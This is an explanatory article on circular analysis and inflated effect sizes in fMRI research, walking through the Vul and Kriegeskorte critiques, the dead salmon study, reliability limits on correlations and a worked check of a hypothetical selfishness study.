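# Circular analysis and inflated effect sizes in neuroimaging: how to check a claim that a brain signal reveals a trait or motive

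## How researchers read traits and intentions from brain activity

Circular analysis, often called double dipping, is using the same data to select a signal and to measure its strength. The risk is especially high in neuroimaging because a brain scan covers so many locations. If researchers search tens of thousands of locations for one that tracks people's anxiety, then report how well it tracks anxiety in the same people, the figure will nearly always be too high. Small samples make the error worse. Because of both practices, brain activity in the published literature seems to predict personality, emotion and intention much better than it really does.

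The best-known critique is *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), by Vul, Harris and colleagues. It set out to explain published results that looked too strong to be true. One was a correlation of 0.88, in 13 people, between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region. To follow the paper's argument or check a similar claim, a reader needs to know what the scanner records and what a few statistical terms mean.

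### From blood oxygen to a number per voxel

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen. When neurons become more active, they use more oxygen, and nearby blood vessels usually increase the oxygen supply by even more. The blood there ends up richer in oxygen, which the scanner can detect because hemoglobin that has lost its oxygen disturbs the magnetic field. Researchers call the result the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

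The scanner divides the head into voxels, blocks of between 1 and 125 cubic millimeters. One image contains between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels, and the scanner takes a new image every two or three seconds. With 100,000 voxels and one image every two seconds, a ten-minute scan produces 30 million numbers for one person.

The changes researchers look for in those numbers are small. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports that when 40 volunteers did mental arithmetic, the signal rose by about 0.37% in the regions that became more active, while blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%. In about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed significantly, however, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal. A reanalysis, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*,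 attributes most of that conflict to imprecise estimates of oxygen use. Its reviewers objected that the 77.2% of voxels it set aside as unreliable might have had no metabolic change, or might have had too little data to show one. The matter looks unsettled. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, a review of the method, reports that even where the signal follows brain activity, it follows the input that neurons receive more closely than the spikes they send out.

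Before any analysis, researchers clean the images, usually blur each voxel slightly into its neighbors, and in most studies stretch each person's brain onto a standard template so that a given voxel sits in roughly the same place in everyone. Almost any task engages most of the brain, since a person has to see the screen and press the buttons. To isolate the mental process they care about, researchers alternate two tasks that differ in one respect, such as reading words and looking at patterns that are not language, and compute the difference at each voxel, called a contrast. If a voxel averages 100.8 units during the patterns and 101.2 during the words, its contrast is 0.4. This reduces the 30 million numbers to one contrast per voxel, which is still 100,000 per person.

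A questionnaire gives only one score per person. To relate that score to brain activity, researchers choose a set of voxels, called a region of interest, and average the signal across it. They can choose the region by anatomy (every voxel in the amygdala, say), by the voxels' activity during the scan, or by both.

### Two kinds of claim

Researchers use these numbers to make two kinds of claim. An across-person correlation compares people, and might show that those with more activity in a region score higher on a trait. Each person contributes one data point, so a study of 13 people has 13 points however long each scan lasted. Decoding compares states within one person, using a pattern of activity to predict what that person is seeing, doing or intending. Each person in a decoding study contributes many observations, and researchers usually build a separate model for each brain.

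A claim about differences between people gives little support to a claim about changes within one person, and vice versa. A correlation between anxiety scores and amygdala activity could be real and still be useless for telling whether someone is anxious at this moment. Likewise, a model that distinguishes a person's plan to add from the same person's plan to subtract has no bearing on who is good at arithmetic. Some researchers also train a decoder on many people's scans to predict each person's trait score. The result is still a claim about differences between people, because it has one data point per person.

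### Correlation, significance and reliability

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect rising line). It equals the covariance of the two measures (how much they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations (how much each varies on its own). For example, five people might have activity levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some brain region and anxiety scores, in the same order, of 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The scores rise with activity except for two swaps between neighbors, and r is 0.8.

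Squaring a correlation (r) gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.8 explains 64% of the variance, 0.3 explains 9%, and 0.1 explains 1%. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022), the largest replicated correlation between a single brain feature and a behavioral measure was 0.16, which explains less than 3% of the variance.

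The correlation r is an effect size. A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed if the two measures were unrelated. With five people, we can find it by counting. There are 120 ways to assign the five anxiety scores to the five people, and 8 of them give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so p is 8/120, or 0.067. (Counting equally strong negative correlations as well would double it.) By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not significant even though r is large. In a sample of 4,000 people, a correlation of 0.05 would easily be significant, though it would explain only 0.25% of the variance.

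A threshold of 0.05 suits a single test, but an fMRI analysis typically runs one test per voxel, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* puts the usual total above 100,000. With 100,000 tests, pure noise would yield about 5,000 "active" voxels at 0.05 and about 100 at 0.001, a common threshold in early studies. Researchers correct for multiple comparisons by using a stricter criterion. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Dividing 0.05 by 100,000 gives 0.0000005, which keeps the chance of even one false voxel below 5%. A more lenient method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false voxels among those reported. At a rate of 5%, a map of 200 significant voxels should contain about 10 false ones. Many studies instead require a large enough cluster of neighboring voxels to pass together,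 on the reasoning that real activity spreads across adjacent tissue and noise mostly doesn't.

In a study that neuroscientists often use as a warning, researchers scanned a dead salmon and found significant voxels, but no clusters remained after they corrected for multiple comparisons. *Go Figure*, an article on how the field presents its images, points out that people often cite the salmon as proof that fMRI is unreliable. The study shows only that fMRI analyses can produce false positives without that correction.

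Correction for multiple comparisons guards against reporting an effect where there is none, but it does not make the size of a surviving correlation accurate. A stricter threshold exaggerates that size more, because only larger estimates pass it.

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when researchers repeat it on the same people. *Model Specification and the Reliability of fMRI Results* describes the usual index, the intraclass correlation, as the ratio of the variance between people to the total variance. If stable differences between people in a brain response have a variance of 4, and fluctuations between sessions add 6, the reliability is 4 out of 10, or 0.4.

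Task-based fMRI has poor test–retest reliability on average. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* cites a meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues that found an average of 0.397 across 90 studies. Standard guidelines label values below 0.4 poor and values from 0.75 excellent. Behavior in the same task can be much more reliable. In *The YOUth cohort study*, an inhibition task had a reliability of 0.85 for people's performance, but 0.44 and 0.52 for their brain activity, depending on the contrast. Reliability varies considerably between tasks and brain regions, so a low average doesn't mean that every fMRI measure is unreliable. Still, an unreliable measure can correlate strongly with something else only by chance, which limits the correlations that an honest study should expect to find.

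### Decoding and cross-validation

The analyses so far are univariate, meaning that they take one voxel or one region at a time. A decoder is usually multivariate, combining many voxels into one prediction. For example, voxels A and B might have signals of 5 and 4, then 3 and 2, on two occasions when a person plans to add, and 4 and 5, then 2 and 3, on two occasions when the person plans to subtract. Neither voxel alone distinguishes the two plans, because its signals for adding and subtracting overlap. But A minus B is +1 both times for adding and −1 both times for subtracting. This difference is a weighted sum, with weights of +1 for A and −1 for B. A linear decoder finds such weights for hundreds of voxels together and classifies a new pattern by whether its weighted sum falls above or below a cut-off.

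A decoder learns its weights from a training set. Its accuracy on that set means very little, because a decoder with more voxels than examples can almost always find weights that sort the examples perfectly, even when the voxels contain only noise. Researchers therefore hold some data back as a test set and score the decoder on that. If it classifies 14 of 20 held-back patterns correctly, its accuracy is 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common options. Statisticians call accuracy on the training data in-sample and accuracy on untouched data out-of-sample.

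Scanning is expensive, and holding back a large test set wastes data that could have improved the decoder. Cross-validation avoids this. Researchers split the data into, say, eight parts, train on seven, test on the eighth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. They then average the eight scores.

*Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (Haynes, Sakai and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the whole procedure. On each trial, eight people privately decided whether to add or subtract two numbers that had not yet appeared. After a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, they saw the numbers, then a screen with four possible answers. The answer each person picked showed whether they had chosen to add or subtract. The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a finger movement during the delay that the decoder might detect.

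Each person did eight scanning runs of 32 trials. For every run, the researchers reduced the delay periods to two patterns, one for planning to add and one for planning to subtract. They trained a classifier on the 14 patterns from seven runs and tested it on the two from the remaining run, repeating this until each run had served as the test. Accuracy was highest at a location on the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex, where it averaged 71%, or roughly 11 of 16 test patterns per person, against a chance level of 50%. Overall activity there was the same for both plans and only the spatial pattern differed, so an ordinary contrast between adding and subtracting would have missed the difference.

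The design is careful, but two details limit what the 71% means. Each pattern pooled roughly 16 trials, so the decoder classified summaries of whole runs, not individual decisions as people made them. The 71% is also the highest score from a search in which the researchers moved a small sphere of voxels across the prefrontal cortex and tested the decoder at each location. Each score comes from held-out runs, but the researchers used those same scores to choose which location to highlight. Researchers have since decoded other kinds of intention, including which movement a person is about to imagine making (*Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals*).

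### Why the best voxels are partly lucky ones

Each voxel's reading combines a real response with noise from the scanner, head movement, heartbeat, breathing, and unrelated thoughts. In a study that compares people, chance differences in who took part add more noise. On average, noise weakens a correlation because it adds variation that the two measures don't share. But the effect differs from voxel to voxel, and with thousands of voxels, noise will push some estimates well above the true correlation and others well below it.

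If three voxels have true effects of 3, 2 and 1, and noise in one scan adds −1, 0 and +4, the measured effects are 2, 2 and 5. Anyone looking for the best voxel will choose the third, which has the weakest true effect, and will report an effect of 5 when the true effect is 1. A second scan would have different noise, and the third voxel's measured effect would most likely fall to near 1. Similarly, Vul and colleagues point out that voxels passing a correlation threshold inevitably carry a large share of noise that happens to favor the correlation. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that noise will inflate one of them. The same applies to choosing the best location in a decoding search or the best of several questionnaires.

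Researchers have to select voxels when there are 100,000 of them, but this becomes a problem when they use the same data to make the selection and to calculate the reported result. The first thing to check about a claim that a brain signal reveals a trait or motive is therefore how the researchers chose the signal and from which data. The next check takes only arithmetic, and it is whether the reported correlation is higher than the reliability of its two measures should allow. If the correlation is plausible, the signal still needs to be tested on data that were not used to choose it or to fit the decoder, and the sample needs to be large enough to estimate the effect precisely. There is little point in asking what the signal reveals about someone's motives until it has passed these checks.

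## Checking whether the same data chose the signal and measured it

In nearly every fMRI paper, researchers select a region, a set of voxels or a stretch of time, and then analyze it in detail. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues argue in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) that this selection is harmless if the result is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, meaning if the effect in question does not exist.

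Under this rule, an analysis is circular if voxels that pass the selection would be more likely than others to show the reported result even if every difference between voxels were noise. If they would be no more likely, the selection does no harm. When an analysis is circular, its effect size and p-value can't be interpreted in the usual way.

Some cases are easy to judge. Researchers who take every voxel in the amygdala from an anatomical map cannot have favored voxels that scored high by chance, because the map contains no information about activity. But if they pick the voxels that correlate best with anxiety and then report that correlation, they have plainly favored voxels that scored high by chance. Vul and colleagues surveyed social neuroscientists to find out how often this happened. Most papers fall somewhere between these cases, because the researchers use one comparison to choose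 the voxels and a related one to reach the conclusion.

The simplest way to satisfy the rule is to select the signal with one set of data and measure it with another. Both sets can come from the same person, scanner and experiment, as long as their noise is independent. Splitting a scan into odd-numbered and even-numbered images fails because noise carries over from one image to the next. Splitting by whole scanning runs is much safer. For claims about differences between people, a second scan of the same 15 volunteers is not enough, because the scanner noise is new but the accidental mix of volunteers is the same.

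### Why a decoder can always sort its own training data

Researchers agree that decoders must be trained and tested on separate data, and the reason is geometric. Suppose a region has 100 voxels and the researchers have 100 activity patterns, 50 from each of two conditions. Each pattern is a point in a 100-dimensional space, with one dimension per voxel. A linear decoder is a flat boundary through that space, with one condition on each side.

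A single cut can always separate one red point from one blue point on a line. A straight line can separate three points on a plane by color, however they are colored, unless all three lie in a row. A flat sheet can do the same for four points in three dimensions unless all four lie in one plane. In general, apart from similar exceptions, a flat boundary can separate up to n points in n − 1 dimensions under any coloring, so it can also separate 100 points in 100 dimensions.

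The same result follows from algebra. The decoder needs one weight per voxel, chosen so that the weighted sum is +1 for every pattern from one condition and −1 for every pattern from the other. This gives 100 equations in 100 unknowns, which have a solution for practically any set of noisy patterns. With two voxels and two patterns, we can solve the equations by hand. If the "add" pattern is (3, 1) and the "subtract" pattern is (2, 2), weights of 0.75 and −1.25 give sums of +1 and −1. If we swap the labels, weights of −0.75 and 1.25 work too. The decoder classifies every pattern correctly under either labeling, even though the patterns contain no information about adding or subtracting.

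Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no published study in systems neuroscience that had trained and tested a classifier on the same data. But they argue that selecting voxels is a cruder form of training a classifier. Training gives each voxel a weight, and selection gives each voxel a weight of 1 (keep) or 0 (discard). If fitting the weights on the test data is unacceptable, so is using that data to select the voxels.

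### Decoding a task from random numbers

The researchers tested this on a real experiment. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects. In one task they judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers asked whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, revealed which category of object a person was seeing and which task they were doing.

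They first compared every pair of conditions at every voxel, using all the runs, and kept each voxel where at least one comparison reached p < 0.001 without correction. Then they used the odd runs for training and the even runs for testing, and averaged the patterns for each condition within each half. To classify a test pattern, they compared it with the training patterns for two conditions and gave it the label of the more similar one, so guessing would be right half the time.

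Accuracy was above 90% for both the task and the category of object. But the researchers got equivalent results, again significantly better than chance, when they put numbers from a random generator through the same steps, even though the training patterns came only from the odd runs and the test patterns only from the even runs.

The error is in the first step. Take four voxels that contain only noise, and suppose that the difference between the two tasks comes out as follows:

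| Voxel | Odd runs | Even runs | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Across all four voxels, the odd runs don't predict the even runs, since the signs agree in two voxels and disagree in the other two. If a researcher uses all the runs to select voxels whose average difference is larger than 2 in either direction, voxels 1 and 4 remain, and the signs agree in both. A voxel passes a test on the full data mostly because its noise happened to have the same sign in both halves, so the selection has already ensured that the "training" data will predict the "test" data.

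When the researchers chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% but remained significant, in line with an earlier study. Both accuracies had been above 90% in the first analysis, so a reader could not have known from the scores alone that the category effect was real but exaggerated and that there was no detectable task effect.

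The task result is more worrying for claims about motives and intentions. A task is a state of mind that the person takes on while looking at the same kind of picture, so it is closer to an intention than an object category is. A paper that reported only the first analysis would have appeared to show that the region carries information about the task.

### A real region with a false difference

Kriegeskorte and colleagues tested whether the problem extends beyond loose thresholds and scattered voxels by simulating a case in which the researchers do almost everything right. The simulated data covered 18,000 voxels, 200 time points and four conditions, A, B, C and D. A block of 100 voxels at the center of the artificial brain responded equally to A and B and not at all to C or D. They added noise and blurred the images slightly.

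They then searched the brain for voxels that responded more to A than to D. The search used a strict threshold (p < 0.0001) and required a cluster large enough to keep the chance of any false cluster below 5%. It found the region they had planted, but with slightly wrong edges, because noise had lifted some inactive voxels over the threshold and pushed some active ones below it.

Finally, they averaged the activity in the region they had found, using the same data, and compared A with B. The true difference was zero. In 100 repetitions of the simulation, the comparison was significant at the 0.05 level 20 times and at the 0.01 level 9 times. A valid test would give about 5 and 1, respectively. In the run they illustrate, the distortion was absent when they used independent data to define the region.

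A small example shows where the false difference comes from. Suppose that four voxels have a true response of 1 to both A and B and of 0 to D, and that noise pushes each response up or down by 1:

| Voxel | Measured A | Measured B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all four voxels, A and B are both 1, which is correct. If D measures 0 in every voxel and the researchers keep only voxels where A minus D is greater than 1, voxels 1 and 2 remain. Their average is 2 for A and 1 for B. A now looks twice as strong as B because the selection favored voxels where noise raised A, regardless of the noise in B.

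The researchers chose voxels by A minus D and reported A minus B. The selection still biases the reported result because both comparisons include condition A. In this design, any result that includes A or D is suspect, but B minus C includes neither.

The distortion is much smaller than in the decoding example. Kriegeskorte and colleagues attribute this to the constraints on the selection. Voxels in a region have to be neighbors, and blurring makes neighbors similar, so the selection can pick up less noise than when researchers choose individual voxels from across a large area. The bias also grows when researchers select from more voxels or noisier ones, so high-resolution scanning is especially vulnerable.

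### Contrasts that look independent

A common defense is that the selection and the test used orthogonal contrasts. A contrast is a set of weights on the conditions. Adding A and B has weights of (1, 1), and subtracting B from A has weights of (1, −1). Two contrasts are orthogonal if the products of their matching weights add up to zero, as they do here (1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0). For example, researchers might choose voxels that respond strongly to A and B together, then test whether those voxels respond more to one than the other. This is fair if the design is balanced.

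But orthogonal weights don't guarantee independent estimates if one condition has more data than the other. Averaging over fewer trials leaves more noise, so with 90 trials of A and 10 of B, the noise in B's average is three times as large. Suppose that no voxel responds to anything, and that the noise is 1 up or down in A and 3 up or down in B. The four possible pairs of measurements (A, B) are (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), and their sums are 4, −2, 2 and −4. Selecting voxels with a positive sum, to find those that respond to both conditions, keeps (1, 3) and (−1, 3). In those two, A averages 0 and B averages 3, so the selected region appears to respond more to B.

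To avoid this bias, the weights used for selection (c₁) and for testing (c₂) must satisfy c₁ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹c₂ = 0, where X is the design matrix, a table with a row for each image and a column for each condition. For two conditions whose responses don't overlap in time, this reduces to 1/n_A − 1/n_B = 0, where n is the amount of data in each condition, so equal amounts meet the requirement. With 90 trials of A and 10 of B, the left side is about 0.011 − 0.1 = −0.089, and the negative sign means that the selection pushes A minus B downward.

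Noise that persists from one image to the next can cause a bias even in a balanced design. Kriegeskorte and colleagues generated 200,000 random time courses, kept the 1% with the highest values of A plus B, and measured A minus B in those. They found no bias with a balanced design and no carry-over in the noise. They did find one when either one condition had more repetitions or the noise was strongly dependent over time. They expect the effect of carry-over to be small in most fMRI studies, and it does not arise in analyses that compare one value per person.

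Unequal conditions are a more practical worry. An experimenter who shows twice as many blocks of faces as of places or objects will bias a test for face preference, even if they select voxels only for responding to pictures in general. That experimenter could show each category for the same time, but in studies of motive and intention, the participants often determine the balance. If the conditions are "chose to cooperate" and "chose to defect", or "answered correctly" and "made an error", the number of trials in each depends on what people did. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that when researchers sort trials by behavior, orthogonal weights will usually fail to give independent results.

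### Looking for the signal where it cannot be

These biases are hard to predict from a description of the analysis. A more direct check is to run the whole analysis on data that cannot contain the effect. If the effect still appears, the analysis produced it.

Random numbers can easily produce what looks like specialization. In another simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave 500 imaginary voxels random responses to four conditions and grouped them by the condition with the highest response. Each group then appeared to be strongly and significantly tuned to its own condition. This was bound to happen, because the largest of four random numbers is on average about one standard deviation above the mean. The same groups would show no preference in a fresh set of random responses.

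This kind of sorting was at issue in a dispute about the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to other things. Grill-Spector, Sayres and Ress (2006), in *High-resolution imaging reveals highly selective nonface clusters in the fusiform face area*, scanned it in fine detail and reported that small clusters highly selective for faces lie among clusters just as selective for other categories of object. If so, the area is not exclusively for faces. Baker, Hutchison and Kanwisher (2007) replied in *Does the fusiform face area contain subregions highly selective for nonfaces?* that the analysis would find selective voxels almost anywhere. They applied it to voxels from the nasal cavity, where nothing responds to pictures, and found apparently selective voxels there too.

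Voxels from the nose have an advantage over random numbers because they come from the same scanner and the same moving head, so their noise has the same irregularities as the brain data. The test showed that the analysis could not support the claim, but it left open whether the face area responds selectively to other objects. McGugin, Gatenby and colleagues later reported reliable selectivity for objects there in *High-resolution imaging of expertise reveals reliable object selectivity*, and linked it to how well people perceive those objects.

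Finding no bias when an analysis is run on null data is weaker evidence than finding some. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend the test but warn that passing it does not prove an analysis sound, and their simulation shows one reason. In pure noise, a properly corrected search finds no region about 95% of the time, so there is usually nothing in which to measure a bias. The false difference between A and B appears when there is a real region with blurry edges.

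### What the dead salmon shows

The dead salmon study shows the need to correct for multiple comparisons, though people often bring it up in discussions of double dipping. Bennett, Baird and colleagues published it in 2009 as *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic salmon*. They searched for a brain signal where none could exist, and their false positives came from uncorrected tests, not from selecting voxels and then measuring them again.

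*Go Figure* traces the common misreading of the study to its only figure, which shows the result before correction. The corrected result appears only in the text. The original team could no longer find its data, so researchers scanned another dead salmon for the 2025 article. They packed the fish in gauze to keep the scanner's vibrations from moving it, and showed it a flashing checkerboard for ten seconds at a time, 20 times over two runs. As in 2009, they found clusters before correction and none after.

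One of the new clusters was only slightly too small to survive correction, and the article points out that a noise cluster could survive in another fish. At a 5% error rate, about one dead salmon in 20 should have such a cluster. To help readers recognize these cases, the researchers recommend also showing the results below the threshold and the size of the signal change. In the salmon, you can then see weak effects scattered without regard to anatomy and continuing into the space around the fish.

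Correction for multiple comparisons would have removed the false activity in the dead salmon. In the simulation, the search already kept the false-cluster rate below 5%, but the difference between A and B was still wrong in a fifth of the runs. Correction limits how often a search finds false regions, but it doesn't ensure that a real region has the right edges.

The two errors make each other worse. Suppose researchers test 100,000 noise voxels at p < 0.01. About 1,000 will pass. If the researchers retest those 1,000 voxels on the same data, every one will pass, because the second test repeats the first. In a paper this can look like confirmation, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues complain that in practice it makes everyone forget how many tests there were. On independent data, only about 10 of the 1,000 would pass. Independent data can therefore filter out most of the false positives from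 a lenient selection, but even a strict selection does not make it safe to reuse the same data.

### How common the error is

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked how often published work breaks the rule by reading all 134 fMRI papers that appeared in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. In 57 of them (42%), they found at least one analysis that measured an effect in data that were not independent of the selection. Another 20 (14%) did not describe their methods well enough to tell. The remaining 57 had no such analysis in the main text, so half of the papers they could judge had the problem. They did not check supplementary materials.

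The 42% includes every paper with at least one circular analysis, even if the paper's main claim did not depend on it. It is therefore not the share of papers that were wrong, and the researchers say they don't believe it is. They could not tell how large the distortions were. Their impression, which they describe as subjective, is that the most common forms are the mildest, such as a bar graph of average activity in a region defined by the same data. In their example, from a 2003 paper led by Kriegeskorte, some bars in the figure are biased, but not the ones that support the conclusions.

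The audit covers one year and five prestigious journals, and one team made all the judgments, so it is a poor guide to how often researchers make the error now. Some current studies take explicit steps to avoid it. *The first comprehensive case study of early-emerging prosopometamorphopsia* examined a condition in which faces look distorted. It chose face-selective voxels from three scanning runs and measured their response in the fourth, rotating the runs "to avoid issues of circularity". *Left hemisphere abnormalities in face-selective activation and functional connectivity in developmental prosopagnosia*, about lifelong difficulty in recognizing faces, used nearly the same procedure.

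Researchers can also select things other than voxels. *Translation direction and word familiarity in word translation* (Kawai, Niioka and colleagues, 2026) studied Japanese learners of English with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which tracks blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp. The analysis assumed a shape for the brain's response, including how long it takes to peak. The researchers tried peak times from 6 to 25 seconds and kept 20 seconds because it gave the best average fit across all participants. They then used that model on the same participants to estimate how strongly each condition activated the brain.

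This breaks the rule, because a model chosen for its fit to the data will also fit some of the noise. The harm is probably slight, because the study chose a single number from a short range and used it for everyone, and each of the four conditions had the same number of blocks. The main positive finding was greater activity for unfamiliar words. The study found no clear difference between translating into English and out of it, so any bias toward finding effects was too weak to create one there. There is more reason to worry about a study that chose among thousands of voxels, or chose a setting because it strengthened the effect the paper reports.

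### The case for using all the data

Researchers who double dip usually have a reason, and the most serious is that splitting the data makes the measurement noisier. A study that uses half its runs to choose voxels has only the other half to measure them, which makes the noise in the final average about 40% larger. In a small study, that could hide a real effect.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept that the loss matters, but only when choosing among valid analyses. They say that a study without enough data to test its hypothesis validly needs more data. Researchers willing to risk more false positives in order to miss fewer real effects can raise the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 or 0.2. That also sacrifices rigor, but by a known amount, whereas nobody knows the error rate of a circular test. Cross-validation recovers much of the lost data, provided the researchers repeat the selection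 in every round without using that round's test runs.

Another defense is that the numbers are only descriptive, because the statistical test took place during the search and a scatterplot or bar graph of the selected region merely illustrates the finding. This seems to me the weakest of the arguments, because the selection distorts the size of the effect being described. The plot is also a poor way to check whether one or two unusual people are driving a correlation. The selection tends to favor voxels where the other points happen to line up with the outliers, so the outliers no longer look unusual. Where researchers can't avoid a circular plot, Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest marking the biased parts in the figure itself, as a last resort.

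In principle, researchers could use all the data, simulate how much the selection inflates the result, and subtract that bias. In 2009 the methods for this did not exist for fMRI, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no study that had tried it. Circular analysis, which they call "the error that beautifies results", also makes results easier to publish, since selection makes data look tidier and closer to the hypothesis.

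### Applying the check to a claim about selfishness

Suppose a paper claims to have found a brain signal for selfishness. In the scanner, people sometimes win money for themselves (A), sometimes win it for a charity (B), and sometimes see a neutral screen (D). The researchers find a region that responds more to A than to D, with proper correction for multiple comparisons. They then report, from the same runs, that this region responds significantly more to A than to B. They add that this difference is larger in people who score higher on a selfishness questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.5.

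The comparison of A with B fails the check because the study selected voxels using A minus D and then measured A minus B in the same runs. As in the simulated region, this would tend to make the response to a person's own money look stronger than the response to the charity's, even if the region responded equally to both. The simulation's false-positive rate of 20% does not carry over to this study, which has a different number of voxels and different noise. We know only that the real rate is above 5%.

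The researchers could avoid the circularity by defining the region from separate runs. They could also choose voxels by their response to A and B together, compared with D, as long as A and B had equal numbers of trials. If participants could decline to play for the charity and the researchers dropped those trials, B would have less data, and the selection would favor voxels where noise happened to raise the response to B. The participants would then look more generous than they are.

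The researchers chose the region for its average response across the whole group, without using questionnaire scores. A voxel that responds strongly on average is no more likely, by chance, to respond more in selfish people than in generous ones. The selection therefore does not inflate the 0.5 correlation with the questionnaire, though it does bias the comparison of A with B in the same data. If the researchers had instead searched the brain for voxels whose response tracked the questionnaire and reported the correlation in those voxels, the 0.5 would be circular and the average response to A would be the safer number.

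## Judging brain–behavior correlations that look too high

A reader can compare a reported correlation with the reliability of its two measures without seeing the data. Vul and colleagues applied this test to fMRI studies of emotion, personality and social behavior, and many published correlations failed it. They blamed circular analysis for most of the failures, which started a dispute with the researchers they had criticized. The exchange also showed that the test is less decisive than Vul and colleagues first claimed.

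### How reliability limits a correlation

Random error in either the brain measure or the behavioral measure weakens the correlation between them. Suppose true differences between people on an anxiety questionnaire have a variance of 8 and random error adds 2. The questionnaire's reliability is then 8 out of 10, or 0.8. If a brain measure has a true variance of 7 and an error variance of 3, its reliability is 0.7.

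Now assume that anxiety and the brain response go together perfectly. Their covariance is √(8 × 7), or 7.48, because random errors don't vary together and so add nothing to it. But the errors do spread the scores out. Each measure now has a standard deviation of √10, and the product of the two is 10. The correlation is 7.48 divided by 10, or 0.748. The general formula is:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

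Vul and colleagues used these same reliabilities and reported the result as .74. They took 0.8 from research on personality questionnaires, where scales for the five main personality factors had reliabilities of 0.73 to 0.78. They thought that the short, improvised scales in many brain-imaging studies could be much less reliable. For fMRI, they cited an average reliability of 0.60 in a memory task, values of 0.4 to 0.7 for the amygdala's response to fearful faces, and typical values just under 0.8 in a learning task. They concluded that the reliability of single voxels would not often exceed 0.7.

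A true correlation of 1 is itself far-fetched, since it would mean that blood flow in one region, during one task, captured everything that makes people differ on a trait. With more modest assumptions, the expected correlation falls quickly. This table assumes a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8:

| Reliability of the brain measure | True correlation 1.0 | True correlation 0.5 | True correlation 0.3 |
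|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The bottom row is close to the average reliability that later meta-analysis found for task-based fMRI (0.397).

The published values were much higher. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003) scanned 13 people during a game that excluded them and reported the 0.88 correlation between distress and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline of the brain. Sander and colleagues (2005) reported a correlation of 0.96 between people's proneness to anxiety and how differently a region at the back of the brain responded to angry speech when they attended to it and when they ignored it. Slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health put that study's sample at 15. A correlation of 0.96 would mean that one brain response explained 92% of the variation in people's proneness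 to anxiety.

Neither value is impossible, because correlations vary a great deal between small samples. If the true correlation were perfect, the expected observed correlation would be 0.748, and a study of 13 people would find 0.88 or more about one time in ten. If the true correlation were 0.5, the chance would be about one in 1,000. The 0.96 is harder to explain by luck, since even with a perfect true correlation, a study of 15 people would find a value that high only about once in 3,000 times. These probabilities apply to a single region that the researchers chose in advance. Such high correlations are far more likely if the researchers search thousands of voxels and report the highest.

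Vul and colleagues originally described such correlations as "impossibly high". They withdrew the phrase after critics objected that a limit on the expected correlation does not limit the correlation in a particular sample. In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) accepted that the only absolute limit is 1. They still maintained that the more often a field reports correlations above 0.74, and the higher those correlations are, the less likely it is that unbiased measurement produced them. A single correlation above 0.74 is therefore a reason to check how the researchers chose their voxels, but it doesn't show that they did anything wrong.

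### Asking researchers how they got their numbers

Vul and colleagues searched for fMRI papers on topics such as jealousy, altruism and grief, and found 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a trait. The published methods sections were too brief to show where the high correlations came from, so Vul's team emailed the authors a few multiple-choice questions. They asked whether the reported correlation came from one voxel or the average of several, whether the researchers had chosen those voxels by anatomy, activity or both, and whether they had used the same data to choose the voxels and measure the correlation.

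Survey replies covered 53 articles. In 28 of them, the researchers had computed the correlation with the trait at every voxel, kept the voxels where it was strong enough, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. Across the whole sample, 23 articles reported the correlation at a single best voxel, which inflates the result further when researchers choose that voxel by its correlation with the trait. Ten articles selected voxels using a contrast between two tasks within each person, which does not by itself favor voxels that happen to track the trait.

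Circular analysis accounted for most of the suspiciously high correlations. Of the 78 above 0.74, 66 came from articles that selected voxels using the same correlation they then reported.

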